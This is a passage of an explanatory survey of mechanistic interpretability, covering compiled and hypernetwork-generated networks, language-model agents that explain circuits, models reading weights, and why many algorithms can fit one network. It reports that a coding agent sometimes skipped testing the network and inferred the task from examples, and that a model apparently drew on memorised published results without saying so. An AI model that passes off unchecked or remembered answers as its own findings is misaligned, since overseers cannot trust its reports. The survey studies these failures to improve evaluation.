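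They could also change which algorithm the network learned. To find the larger of the last two numbers, it normally computes

max(x_t, x_{t−1}) = x_{t−1} + ReLU(x_t − x_{t−1}).

When they removed the MLPs, an attention head learned to copy the larger number instead. In a task about a spring, the network usually calculates each position from the previous two and the current input:

y_t = y_{t−1} − y_{t−2} + x_t.

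When they hid those two positions, it learned

y_t = −y_{t−3} + x_t + x_{t−1},

which follows from the first formula by substitution. The architecture and the available inputs therefore largely determine which program emerges. For the same reason, a program from a Discrete Transformer is only weak evidence about what an ordinary transformer does on the same task, though it can be a useful candidate to test there. The restrictions also limit what the network can do. Since each head copies a single number, combining information from many positions may require more layers as the input gets longer.

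### Networks that generate other networks

In *Generating Interpretable Networks using Hypernetworks*, Liao, Liu and Tegmark (2023) looked for algorithms that nobody had written down in advance. They used a hypernetwork, which is a network that outputs the weights of another network. Its β setting controls how much it favours simple weights over accurate results. The idea is that weights with a simple, regular pattern are easier for people to understand.

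The generated networks had to add up the absolute values of 16 numbers using 48 hidden neurons. Liao and colleagues expected the obvious method, with two neurons per number:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

Across 33 random seeds, they found this method and two others. The most common, which they call the pudding algorithm, relies on the identity

|x| = 2 ReLU(−x) + x.

For the numbers 3 and −2, the first term contributes 2 × (0 + 2) = 4 and the plain sum contributes 3 − 2 = 1, which gives the correct total of 5. All the numbers can share one neuron for the plain sum, so this method needs 17 neurons for 16 numbers instead of 32. Adding a large constant before the ReLU and subtracting it afterwards preserves the sum even if it is negative.

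The third method points many neurons in random directions and adds their outputs, which gives only a rough approximation of the right answer. It always appeared first in training and was sometimes replaced by one of the other two. Even the pudding algorithm was almost always imperfect in practice. The obvious method was the most accurate but the hardest to learn.

This approach automatically produces networks, but people still have to work out the algorithms. Liao and colleagues did so by looking at drawings that place strongly connected neurons close together. They then defined measurements of the weights to sort the remaining networks automatically.

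Some of the hypernetworks could also generate working networks for other numbers of inputs without further training. These hypernetworks assigned neurons to inputs at random, while the others had memorised an assignment for 16 inputs.

Liao and colleagues also trained a network on the same task in the usual way. It was more accurate than the generated networks, but its weights showed no clear pattern. They suspect it uses a messier version of the pudding algorithm, in which several neurons can serve one input and the rest connect to every input with varying strengths.

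## Candidates proposed by language models

Program extraction often ends with a matrix or a group of neurons that somebody still has to interpret. Researchers now give some of this work to language models, which can suggest what a component does from experimental results. In the simplest version, a researcher runs a fixed set of experiments, puts the results in a prompt and asks for a single explanation, which the model can't check.

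An agent, which is a language model that can run code or other tools, can instead work in a loop:

1. It looks at the results so far, such as the tokens that an attention head attends to.
2. It writes one or more hypotheses that would explain them.
3. It runs an experiment to test a hypothesis.
4. It keeps the hypothesis if the prediction holds. Otherwise it revises the hypothesis and runs another experiment.

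*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* describes an agent that studied the circuit for identifying indirect objects. Its initial sentences all involved one person giving something to another, so a single guess from them could not have settled whether a head depended on the idea of giving. To find out, the agent tried the opening "Sarah and Michael went to the park. Sarah talked to".

### Python programs for attention heads

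Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, used a short version of this loop, with one round of revision. For each attention head, they asked a language model for a Python function that takes a sentence and predicts how much each token attends to every other token. A computer can score such a function automatically, which is harder with an explanation in words. The procedure has six steps:

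1. Record the head's attention patterns on short, simple stories.
2. Keep the strongest 2.5 percent of attention weights and list them as pairs of tokens in a prompt.
3. Ask Claude Sonnet 4 to write a function that reproduces the patterns. The function may use standard software for analysing grammar.
4. Score the function, show Claude the sentences on which it did best and worst, and ask for a revised version.
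5. Keep whichever version scores higher on held-out sentences.
6. Try all the functions on all the heads, and assign each head the one that fits best.

The score is

overlap = Σ min(actual, predicted) / Σ max(actual, predicted),

where the sums cover all pairs of tokens. Suppose a token gives 80 percent of its attention to the first token and 20 percent to the previous one, while the program predicts 100 percent for the first token. The overlap is then 0.8 / (1 + 0.2), or 67 percent. An overlap of 70 percent means that the program puts about 82 percent of the attention in the right place.

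Generating the programs cost about $150. The collection contains fewer than 1,000 programs according to the abstract, but 1,664 according to the main text, one for each head in BERT, GPT-2 small, TinyLlama-1.1B and Llama-3B. The overlap figures also vary. The abstract gives a median of up to 70 percent, and the main text gives means of 69 percent for GPT-2, 74 percent for TinyLlama and 79 percent for Llama-3B. In an appendix, the means for GPT-2 and TinyLlama are 61 and 67 percent. BERT's heads were much harder to fit, perhaps because they can attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones.

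The sixth step, choosing from the whole collection, raised the mean overlap from 46 to 61 percent for GPT-2 and from 28 to 67 percent for TinyLlama, according to the appendix. For 95.8 percent of GPT-2's heads and 99.9 percent of TinyLlama's, the best program was one that Claude had written for a different head. Claude was therefore more useful for generating many candidates than for interpreting any particular head.

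To test whether the programs capture what the network needs, Hayes and colleagues replaced the heads' attention patterns with the programs' predictions, starting with the best-fitting heads. With a quarter of the heads replaced, perplexity rose by as little as 16 percent on average. The networks also answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before with 30 to 40 percent of their heads replaced.

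In GPT-2 and Llama-3B, removing the same heads altogether always raised perplexity more than replacing them with programs did. In TinyLlama, however, there was no difference until about a quarter of the heads were gone. On the multiple-choice questions, GPT-2 did about as well without the heads as with the programs until roughly half were gone. The likely reason is that many of the best-fitting heads attend mostly to the first token, which is easy to imitate, and contribute little.

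Even a perfect match to a head's attention pattern would leave much of the head unexplained, because the pattern shows which positions the head attends to but not what it copies from them. The replaced heads kept their learned weights for copying. Wang and colleagues could justify calling certain heads "name movers" only after calculating what those heads write.

The program also takes the sentence as input, whereas the head takes activations that earlier layers have computed. A program that uses ready-made software to find a verb's subject doesn't explain how the network finds it. The program also doesn't show how the head works with other heads.

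### Testing agents on known circuits

An agent's explanations are easier to check when the network's algorithm is known. For *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) therefore built AgenticInterpBench, a benchmark of 84 small transformers from InterpBench, which follow known programs. They left out the circuits for identifying indirect objects because an agent might remember the published answer.

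The agent receives the circuit and some examples of inputs and outputs. For each of the 163 components, it has to choose one of five role labels and describe the component's role in words. It also has to work out the overall task.

Their agent, HyVE (Hypothesize, Validate, Explain), handles one component at a time. It plans and runs an observation, writes a hypothesis, then plans and runs an intervention to test it. If the result counts against the hypothesis, the agent writes a new one, up to a total of three. It sees the five labels only after finishing all the components, so they can't influence its hypotheses.

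One of the networks computes the fraction of tokens so far that are "x", which was also Lindner and colleagues' example for Tracr. HyVE found that the first MLP layer's output differed in size between "x" and other tokens, and proposed that this layer detects "x". It proposed testing this by swapping the layer's activations between the two kinds of token, in both directions. If the proposal was right, the fractions would change as if the tokens had been exchanged.

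Khan and colleagues ran HyVE with four language models:

| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct role labels | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Quality of role descriptions (0 to 1) | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Correct task descriptions | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Code that ran without errors | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |

Two language models rated each role description as wrong, partly right or correct, and the lower rating counted. Human raters largely agreed with these ratings on a sample.

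The labels are much easier to get right than the descriptions. The benchmark has 43 attention heads, and exactly 43 components are labeled "aggregator" or "router", which suggests that those two labels apply only to attention heads and the other three only to MLP layers. If so, always choosing the most common label for each type of component would be right 64 percent of the time, almost as often as Qwen was.

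Khan and colleagues checked 17 components by hand to find out where the agents went wrong. The hypotheses from GPT-5.4, Claude and Gemini almost always followed from what the agent had observed. The models' plans for testing these hypotheses were weaker, averaging 1.71 out of 2 for GPT-5.4, 1.41 for Gemini and 1.24 for Claude.

In one case, an agent guessed that a layer detects spam by combining information from earlier tokens. It planned to swap the layer's activations and disable one neuron to see whether performance dropped, but these tests wouldn't show whether the layer combines information. GPT-5.4 planned the best tests, but nearly half of its code failed to run, often because of ordinary programming errors. A hypothesis can follow from the observations and still be wrong, so the first guesses may have been less accurate than these scores suggest.

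Testing improved the results. Without the testing stage, the share of correct task descriptions fell from 83 to 69 percent with Gemini and from 75 to 65 percent with Claude. With GPT-5.4 it fell only from 63 to 60 percent, probably because many of its tests never ran.

An agent that chooses its own method may skip the tests. Khan and colleagues gave 31 of the circuits to Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, using the same Claude model. It intervened on the network in only 15 cases, and in four it inferred the task from the examples without loading the network. Its task descriptions were still correct just as often as HyVE's, so a correct description is poor evidence that an agent has understood the circuit.

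### Adding three numbers in Llama-3-8B

The benchmark networks are small and follow tidy programs. For a more realistic case, Khan and colleagues ran HyVE on a circuit that another team had found in Llama-3-8B, a language model trained in the usual way. The circuit adds three numbers and has ten components, including attention heads that carry the numbers to the last token, late MLP layers, and heads whose output points to the right answer although the network hardly depends on them. Khan's team established the reference roles with their own interventions, and three people rated the agents' descriptions.

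| | Correct | Partly correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 2 | 7 |

Gemini had the best role descriptions on the benchmark but the worst here. It often described a component as causing the answer because the component's output was correlated with the answer, a mistake researchers can also make with probes. Ten components are too few for a reliable ranking, but a good benchmark score doesn't guarantee good results on an ordinary language model.

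### Comparing agents with published accounts

For most real circuits, the only available reference answer is the explanation that human researchers have published. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* compared an agent's explanations with published accounts of six circuits. Two of the circuits identify indirect objects, and the others handle tasks such as completing acronyms or tracking which object is in which box.

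The agent, built on Claude Opus 4.1, ran an average of 4.5 rounds of experiments per component. For comparison, the researchers gave the same language model the results of a fixed set of experiments in a single prompt. GPT-5 then matched each explanation to one of the published roles. Neither system consistently reproduced the published accounts, and the agent did about as well as the single prompt.

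The loop may still be useful, because the comparison scores only the final answer and leaves out any checks of whether a hypothesis holds on new kinds of sentences. Each circuit also has only a few published roles, which makes it easier to match one without any evidence.

Another problem is that the model may remember published results. When the researchers asked Claude directly about the indirect-object circuit, it could list the heads and their roles. It could also guess an algorithm similar to the published one for tracking objects in boxes. During the analysis, however, it never mentioned recognising the indirect-object task, and most of its explanations did not use the published terms, so reading them would not have been enough to reveal the problem.

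To measure how much Claude relied on memory, the researchers mixed randomly shuffled values into the experimental results for the indirect-object task. Both systems did much worse once the shuffled values exceeded 70 percent of the mixture, so they must have used the results to some extent. With less noise, their scores hardly changed, which could mean that Claude was relying on memory or that the real pattern was still visible.

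Some of the published labels were also doubtful. Earlier researchers had described one attention head in Pythia-160M, a small language model, as a "previous-token head". The agent's experiments did not consistently show this pattern, so the researchers checked the head on 150 passages of varied text. The previous token received the most attention in only 42 percent of cases. The label might still describe what the head does in the original task, but an agent that rejected it for good reason would have lost marks.

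### Swapping components

The same researchers propose a test that doesn't need a published answer. If two attention heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should make little difference to the network. The researchers swapped the weights that determine where the two heads attend and, separately, the weights that determine what the heads write. Each time, they measured how much the network's next-token probabilities changed. They use the average of the two changes as a distance between the heads.

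An agent's explanations imply a grouping of the heads by described role. A silhouette score measures how well this grouping fits the distances between heads. It ranges from −1 to 1 and is positive when heads are, on average, closer to their own group than to the nearest other group.

| Grouping | Average score across five circuits |
|---|---|
| Random | −0.28 to −0.18 |
| Single prompt | −0.09 to 0.02 |
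| Agent | −0.13 to 0.07 |
| Published | 0.02 to 0.21 |

In four of the five circuits, groupings with higher scores tended to agree more with the published groupings. But the test only checks which heads belong together, so an agent could group them correctly and still describe every group wrongly. Two heads that hardly affect the output would also seem interchangeable, even if they did different things.

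### Reading weights directly

In November 2026, Takehi and colleagues at MIT reported that GPT-6 Astra could tell what small networks do by reading their weights as text. They also reported that it could edit the weights and write new networks without training. They called this weight-space programming. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026) repeated the study with Claude Opus 5.5. It used more attempts, added untrained networks as controls, and set the grading rules in advance.

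In a test by Kundu, Claude correctly identified the main induction head, a known mechanism, in all 15 attempts. Kundu trained three small transformers, one on Python code, one on English and one on Japanese written in Latin letters, then removed the parts that link activations to particular characters. Claude could do calculations on the remaining weights but could not run the networks.

Claude multiplied the weight matrices of different heads to check whether a later head could use the output of an earlier previous-token head. Elhage and colleagues introduced this approach, and the prompt had not suggested it. However, for the Python and English networks, Claude usually also named heads that copy only weakly.

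Claude was much worse at working out what the networks had been trained on. It answered "English" in all 15 attempts. Its own calculations suggested that the Python network distinguished about 75 to 100 characters, compared with 26 to 38 for the others, but it explained this evidence away.

In another test, Kundu gave networks for four simple control tasks the same numbers of inputs and outputs, which happened to match those of a lunar-landing game. Claude named that game in 26 of 28 attempts. But it correctly recognised all ten untrained networks in the study, so it wasn't naming a task for any set of weights.

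In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) found a similar pattern when Claude Opus 5.5 read the weights of image classifiers. One network had learned CIFAR-10, a standard dataset with four kinds of vehicle and six kinds of animal. Claude noticed that the output weights separate the ten classes into these two groups. When Ahmed rearranged the outputs, Claude still found the two groups in the weights. But it relied on its memory of the dataset's usual order to tell which class was which, so it was wrong about every pair of classes it interpreted.

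Claude also reported reading the first and last layers closely but only sampling the middle, where much of an algorithm may lie. Following a computation through several layers is difficult even for a language model trained to do it. In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained a language model to predict the outputs of small transformers from their weights. When it had to simulate a whole MLP block at once, it got stuck at about 45 percent because it relied on the input tokens and ignored the weight matrices. Training in stages worked much better. They concluded that the main difficulty was combining the steps rather than reading the numbers.

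### Written networks and trained networks

Weights are much easier to read if they were written to follow a program. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026), GPT-6 Astra wrote the weights of a network that plays Breakout, a game in which a paddle keeps a ball in play. Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 then each translated the network into Python without running it. Both Python programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested.

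Astra wrote a Breakout network for the original study in which only 815 of the 20,486 weights are nonzero. The network predicts where the ball will land and moves the paddle there. Like a compiled transformer, it has a definite program to recover.

Trained networks were harder to interpret. Goworek and colleagues trained one to play a game in which moles pop up from nine holes and the player has to walk to a mole and hit it. Astra found the nine holes from the weights and named the game correctly, but its answer wrongly described the player as catching a mole by stepping on it. The player has to choose the "do nothing" action to hit the mole. A person can also see the positions of the holes in a simple plot of the first layer's weights, but not the rule for hitting a mole.

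These abilities have improved quickly. Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, gave the same answer for 19 of 20 game-playing networks, while Opus 5, from July 2026, identified 28 of 29 networks correctly. The language models used for the attention programs, HyVE and the comparison with published circuits are all older than Opus 5, so stronger models might do considerably better on those tests, especially where the problem was faulty code.

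### Edits that work for different reasons

Kundu's results show why an edit that has the predicted effect often doesn't confirm that the language model has understood the network. One network had failed to drive a car up a hill because it always pushed right, and Claude's best edit raised its success rate from 0 to 100 percent. But Claude did this by writing a standard controller into a few neurons, which overrode the rest of the network. In nine of ten repairs across two tasks, it switched the trained neurons off altogether.

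Astra and Claude also improved the same small language model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, which often repeated itself until it ran out of space for an answer. Astra removed a direction from the output of two middle layers, which raised the score on a set of maths problems from 7.9 to 48.1 percent. Claude left those layers unchanged and instead evened out the output probabilities, made the word "Wait" less likely and made it easier for the model to stop reasoning. This raised the score from 6.7 to 58.1 percent. Both edits greatly reduced the share of answers that ran out of space, so we can't tell from these improvements alone which edit, if either, removed the original cause.

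## How many different algorithms pass the same test

An interchange intervention is harder to pass than the edits in Kundu's study, because a candidate has to predict the network's output for every swap, including swaps that should produce a wrong answer. But a perfect score does not rule out the alternatives. Candidates that contradict each other can all pass for the same network. (The networks that learned the Clock and the Pizza are a different case, since those algorithms belonged to separate networks.)

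### Listing every explanation of a tiny network

Méloux and colleagues trained a network to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network had only two hidden layers of three neurons, so they could check every circuit in it. They found 85 circuits that still computed XOR perfectly after they deleted the rest of the network.

Next they looked for ways to read each circuit as a series of logic gates, such as AND and OR. A reading assigns each neuron a threshold, above which its activation counts as 1 and below which it counts as 0, and a gate that turns its inputs into its output. The circuits averaged 535.8 valid readings each, or about 45,500 in total.

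The researchers also worked in the opposite order, starting from two XOR formulas and searching for groups of neurons that could hold the intermediate values. They accepted a mapping only if its interchange accuracy was 100 percent. Both formulas passed, with 159 different mappings in total, so a perfect score was not enough to determine which formula the network computes or where it computes it.

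### Two readings of the same neurons

For another XOR network of the same size, Méloux and colleagues list all 24 readings of a single circuit with four hidden neurons. Two of them agree on every hidden neuron and differ only at the output:

```
neuron 1 = not (A and B)
neuron 2 = not (A or B)
neuron 3 = neuron 1 implies neuron 2
neuron 4 = neuron 1 or neuron 2

Reading 1:  output = not neuron 3
Reading 2:  output = neuron 4 and not neuron 3
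```

Here "x implies y" is 0 only if x is 1 and y is 0. Written out in full, the two XOR formulas are

not (not (A and B) implies not (A or B))

and

(not (A and B) or not (A or B)) and not (not (A and B) implies not (A or B)).

The second formula relies on an intermediate gate, neuron 4, that the first does without.

| A, B | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 | Reading 1 | Reading 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
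| 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 or 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The readings would disagree only if neurons 3 and 4 were both 0, which no input causes. An interchange intervention can create this case. If a researcher runs the network on (0, 1) but gives neuron 4 its value from (1, 1), Reading 1 predicts an output of 1 and Reading 2 predicts 0. The search tested readings only on ordinary inputs, so both passed. Many of the 45,500 readings of the first network might also fail a test that uses interchange interventions.

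Other readings differ because they set the thresholds differently. Neuron 1 is most active when both inputs are 0, less active when one of them is 1, and least active when both are. With a threshold of −0.003 it computes "not both", and with 0.321 it computes "neither". In half of the 24 readings, neurons 1 and 2 exchange these roles. One could also describe each neuron as counting the 1s, but not in a reading that allows only two values. Some of the ambiguity therefore comes from the restriction to logic gates.

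The totals also overstate how many different algorithms fit. Méloux and colleagues count the same formula in two places as two explanations, since each makes a different claim about the network. They also count two circuits separately even if they differ by only one connection. When they tried all 56 XOR formulas up to a certain depth on the second network, the interchange test ruled out 52 and left four.

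### Larger networks and more tasks

Méloux and colleagues repeated the search on networks of different sizes, trained on various logic gates. The table gives the median number of explanations, excluding networks for which they found none.

| Neurons per hidden layer | Readings of circuits | Mappings with perfect interchange accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38 | 8 |
| 5 | 910,000 | 3,700 |

Fewer than 2 percent of the trained networks had exactly one valid mapping, and none had exactly one reading. The researchers undercounted the readings because they skipped circuits containing most of the network and did not consider gates spread over several neurons.

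Training on several tasks had the opposite effect. With three neurons per layer, the number of explanations fell as the researchers trained the network to compute more gates at once, from one up to four. Beyond four there was no clear change. The number probably fell because a network that computes more gates has less spare capacity, so fewer of its parts can substitute for one another.

Large language models are far bigger than these networks but also perform far more tasks, so the number of explanations that would fit a language model is hard to predict from these trends. The researchers checked one larger network, which tells handwritten 0s from 1s and has two layers of 128 neurons followed by three layers of three. They found 3,209 circuits that could replace its last few layers. Each works when joined to all the earlier layers, so the whole network has at least 3,209 circuits.

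Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should show why. That is reasonable, but their evidence for larger models covers only circuits. It does not show that language models have many incompatible algorithms with perfect interchange accuracy.

### Why a flexible map can match anything

The XOR experiments matched variables to groups of neurons. DAS is more flexible, since it rotates the activations before swapping. One can go further and replace the rotation with any invertible function φ, so that the intervention becomes

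h_new = φ⁻¹(φ(h_base), with the chosen coordinates taken from φ(h_source)).

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with no restriction on φ, any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network that solves the task. The proof makes five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs can be put in a list, even an infinite one. This is true of all finite texts.
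2. Different inputs produce different activations at every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
3. At every layer, each possible output has some activations that would lead to it.
4. The network has enough layers and neurons to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron per layer to spare.
5. The network solves the task.

The earlier example of adding three numbers illustrates the idea of the proof. With base input (1,2,3) and source input (4,5,7), AB-first, which stores a+b, predicts 12 after the swap, and BC-first, which stores b+c, predicts 13.

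Suppose φ writes a unique code number for each input into every coordinate. It might turn the activations for (1,2,3) into (17, 17) and those for (4,5,7) into (42, 42). Swapping the first coordinate then gives (42, 17), a combination no input produces. The 42 identifies the source and the 17 identifies the base, which is enough to work out what either candidate predicts.

Since (42, 17) never occurs naturally, φ⁻¹ can map it to any activations not already assigned to another combination. We choose activations that make the rest of the network output 12 if we want AB-first to pass, or 13 if we want BC-first to pass. The third assumption guarantees that both kinds exist. There are infinitely many of each, so every swapped combination can have its own activations and φ stays invertible. The full proof repeats this construction layer by layer.

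In this example, the map determines whether the output is 12 or 13, and the network only carries out the last step, so we can't learn how the network adds from a perfect score. Sutter and colleagues describe the construction as extreme overfitting. They prove that a suitable map exists, but not that training on a limited number of examples could find it.

The assumptions are plausible for large language models. Sutter and colleagues proved that transformers with random weights almost surely satisfy the second, if one ignores rounding. The third can fail in theory, though language models seem able to produce all their outputs in practice. But the theorem does not apply to maps that only rotate the activations, because a rotation can't send each swapped combination to its own location.

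### Perfect scores on untrained networks

To find out what training can achieve in practice, Sutter and colleagues used a small invertible neural network as the map. They began with the task of deciding whether two pairs of objects match, which Geiger and colleagues had used for DAS. With linear maps, the candidate that first computes the two equalities fitted much worse in the third layer than in earlier ones, which might suggest that the equalities are stored early and are no longer available later. With the non-linear map, the candidate fitted almost perfectly in every layer, so the fit no longer gave evidence of where the equalities are stored.

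The most complex maps also reached more than 80 percent interchange accuracy on untrained networks. But the candidate that stores the first object's identity stayed near chance with every kind of map. The activations seem to contain that identity, and Sutter and colleagues suspect their map was too small to use it. A flexible search can therefore still reject a candidate, but the cause may be the limits of the search.

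They then studied indirect object identification in Pythia, a family of language models. Their candidate algorithm has a single variable, which records whether the two names repeat in the same order ("A and B ... A gave it to") or in reverse ("A and B ... B gave it to"). The algorithm uses this variable to choose the name that completes the sentence.

Of the Pythia models tested, only those with 160 million and 410 million parameters learn this task. The candidate algorithm could still be aligned with the smaller models, which fail at the task. On models with random weights, interchange accuracy was 100 percent at every size.

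The theorem does not cover untrained models, because they can't solve the task, but the explanation is probably similar. Random weights scramble the text without destroying the information in it, so a trained map can recover which names appeared and push the output towards the right one.

In the 410-million-parameter model, an eight-layer map fitted almost perfectly at every stage of training, even though the model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 steps. Maps with one or two layers reached a perfect fit later in training. The linear map came close to a perfect fit only in the fully trained model, and its accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's performance.

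This suggests that linear maps reveal more about what the model has learned. Sutter and colleagues share this intuition but say they can't justify it formally. The linear map sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy, so the map may also have learned part of the task.

The non-linear map failed on test sentences with names that were not in its training data. It had apparently learned something about particular names instead of finding a variable the model uses for names in general. The linear maps that Wu and colleagues trained on a random LLaMA had also failed to transfer.

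For large models, these results mainly affect research with non-linear maps. The BlackboxNLP shared task reported gains from non-linear components. Those methods may find variables that rotations miss, or the maps may perform more of the computation themselves. Restricting the search to linear maps avoids the theorem but assumes that networks store information linearly, and there is growing evidence that they don't always do so. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma.

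### The dispute over subspaces

Linear maps also face an objection. In 2023, Makelov, Lange and Nanda described an "interpretability illusion" in interventions on subspaces. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) explains the illusion using two perpendicular directions. Activations along one direction vary between inputs but don't affect the output, while activations along the other are the same for all inputs but would affect the output if changed.

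One direction in a network's activations may differ between two inputs without affecting the output, while another can affect the output but normally barely varies. If a researcher swaps activations between the inputs along a line between these two directions, the difference along the first changes the activation along the second. The output then changes as the candidate algorithm predicts, although the network never uses this route on its own. Makelov and colleagues concluded that a candidate that matches in this way does not describe the network's mechanism.

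Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, who had earlier run the price experiment on Alpaca, replied in 2024. According to Sutter and colleagues, Wu's group argued that a variable the network really uses may lie partly along directions that later layers ignore, so a match that includes such directions isn't necessarily an illusion. Méloux and colleagues report that Wu's group also argued that matches found by DAS still let researchers predict and control what the network does.

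Part of the disagreement is about what an explanation is for. Someone who wants to steer a network may not mind if the intervention works through a pathway the network doesn't otherwise use, but this should matter to someone who wants to know how the network normally reaches its answer.

### Joining two unrelated directions

*Parasite Features* describes a broader version of the problem, in which both directions may be active in normal use. One separates inputs by some property, and the other steers the output. A map can join the two even if the network never connects them. Sutter and colleagues call the result a parasite feature.

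The main example is a deliberately absurd grammar rule: verbs are singular after masculine subjects and plural after feminine ones. A competent language model continues both "The man next to the counter" and "The woman next to the counter" with "is", so it doesn't follow this rule.

Suppose the activations have just two coordinates, one for the subject's gender and one for the verb's number. "Man" gives (−1, −1) and "woman" gives (1, −1). The network writes "are" if the second coordinate is above 0, and otherwise "is". Swapping one coordinate of a linear map changes the activations to

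h_new = h_base + (r · (h_source − h_base)) w,

where r is the direction along which the intervention reads the difference between the two inputs, and w is the direction in which it then moves the activations. In a general linear map, r and w can differ as long as r·w = 1.

Let r be (1, 0) and w be (1, 1). With "man" as the base and "woman" as the source, the difference along r is 2. The intervention adds 2 × (1, 1) to (−1, −1), which gives (1, 1), and the network outputs "are". The map read the subject's gender and changed the verb's number, so gender only seems to control the verb.

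In a rotation, r and w have to be the same direction. The best choice here is halfway between the two coordinates, at 45 degrees, which moves the activations to (0, 0), exactly on the boundary. If the genders were further apart, at −2 and 2, the same rotation would move the activations to (0, 1) and the network would output "are". Rotations can therefore also produce parasite features, but they can't amplify a small difference between inputs as other linear maps can.

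Sutter and colleagues prove that a perfect match exists under fairly general conditions. When the two directions are perpendicular, the map can use w = d + λs, where d is the separating direction, s is the steering direction and λ sets the strength of the push. A suitable λ has to satisfy

(m + t) / 2δ < λ < g / v.

Here t is the threshold that activations must cross along s to change the output, m is the largest distance of any input from zero along s, and g is the smallest distance from any input to the threshold. The two groups of inputs lie at least 2δ apart along d, and v is the largest spread within a group. The lower limit ensures that a swap between groups always changes the output when it should, and the upper limit ensures that a swap within a group never changes it. In the toy example, δ and m are 1 and t is 0, so λ must exceed 0.5. There is no upper limit because all inputs in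 a group are identical.

These conditions don't require the network to use d in computing the output. The theorem for rotations has stricter conditions, mainly that the groups lie far enough apart.

### Gender, verbs and film reviews

In the experiment on real language models, Sutter and colleagues used a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation. It rotates all the activations, then applies a linear transformation to two of the coordinates. They trained it on 400 pairs of sentences with singular subjects.

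In Pythia-1B, swapping the learned coordinate from a sentence about a woman into one about a man made plural verbs much more likely relative to singular ones. The new map did this more consistently than a pure rotation. In GPT-2 medium, the rotation worked about equally well, possibly because ordinary DAS also found a parasite feature there, but the researchers did not investigate further.

To see what the map had found in Pythia-1B, the researchers moved test sentences to many points in the two-coordinate space and recorded how the output changed. Masculine and feminine subjects separated along one diagonal, while the preference for singular or plural verbs changed along the other. When they repeated this for ordinary agreement between a verb and a singular or plural subject, the inputs already lay in the regions that produced the matching verb, as one would expect if the network used the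 same information to choose the verb.

Another test used Llama-3.1-8B and sentences such as "The concert was impressive and rewarding", followed by a question about the sentiment. The adjectives should determine the answer, but the map learned to treat entertainment as positive and food as negative. On average, swapping between the two categories made the intended answer 37 times as likely relative to the other one, even though all the nouns and adjectives in the test were new. Parasite features can therefore pass a transfer test like the one that the non-linear map failed with new names, because the model represents both the topic and the sentiment of new words and the map adds only the connection between them.

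These tests show that parasite features can occur in language models of a realistic size. They don't show how many published matches are parasite features, since the researchers deliberately chose properties that should be unrelated.

### The carry in two-digit addition

A parasite feature is harder to recognise when the candidate algorithm is plausible. The benchmark by Mueller and colleagues includes an obvious candidate for two-digit addition, which adds the ones digits, adds the tens digits and stores a carry if the ones digits add up to 10 or more. 27 + 64 requires a carry but 18 + 11 doesn't, so copying the carry variable from the second problem into the first makes the candidate output 81 instead of 91.

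In the benchmark, rotations had failed to locate this variable in Llama-3.1-8B. Sutter and colleagues found a strong match with the slightly more flexible map, and the best match was in layer 20. By the usual standard, this would count as good evidence that Llama stores a carry there. But the two coordinates showed the same pattern as in the gender experiment. Problems with and without a carry were separated along one diagonal, while moving along the other diagonal raised or lowered the answer by 10.

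The researchers then removed these two coordinates from the activations:

| Llama-3.1-8B | Accuracy on two-digit addition |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 99.1% |
| Without the two coordinates of the match | 98.8% |
| Without two random coordinates (average of 10 trials) | 99.12% |

The drop is slightly larger than for random coordinates but still tiny. Of the 100 possible pairs of ones digits, 45 require a carry, so losing the carry should have caused far more errors. The test is inconclusive because language models can compensate for missing parts, as GPT-2's backup heads did.

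Sutter and colleagues also trained the same kind of map to make the carry change the answer by each amount from 1 to 9 instead of 10. Accuracy was at least 96.6 percent for every amount. No sensible method of addition has a carry worth 7, so the success with 10 is weak evidence that Llama uses the carry in this way.

The argument is less clear-cut here than for gender and verbs. Sutter and colleagues have no general definition of when two directions in a network are unrelated, but they suggest it is enough that the directions represent unrelated concepts or don't interact in the network's computation. A carry and the tens digit are related concepts, so the argument here depends on the experiments. Llama may also store a carry somewhere else, perhaps in a non-linear form that this map could not find.

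## How to choose between algorithms that all fit

The same kind of map that fitted the carry in Llama also fitted nine false versions of it, so the fit alone didn't show that the finding was real. A candidate's score means little without the scores of its rivals. Researchers do best to list the rivals before testing anything, as Wu and colleagues did with their four programs for checking a price, because otherwise they may be tempted to stop at the first candidate that scores well. Even then, a comparison can only show which candidate on the list fits best, and that candidate is still wrong if the network's real algorithm isn't on the list.

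The competing algorithms also have to be precise enough to make different predictions, and the researcher has to find inputs where those predictions differ. Ordinary inputs may not be enough. For example, Méloux and colleagues found two interpretations of an XOR circuit that agree on every ordinary input and can be told apart only by swapping activations.

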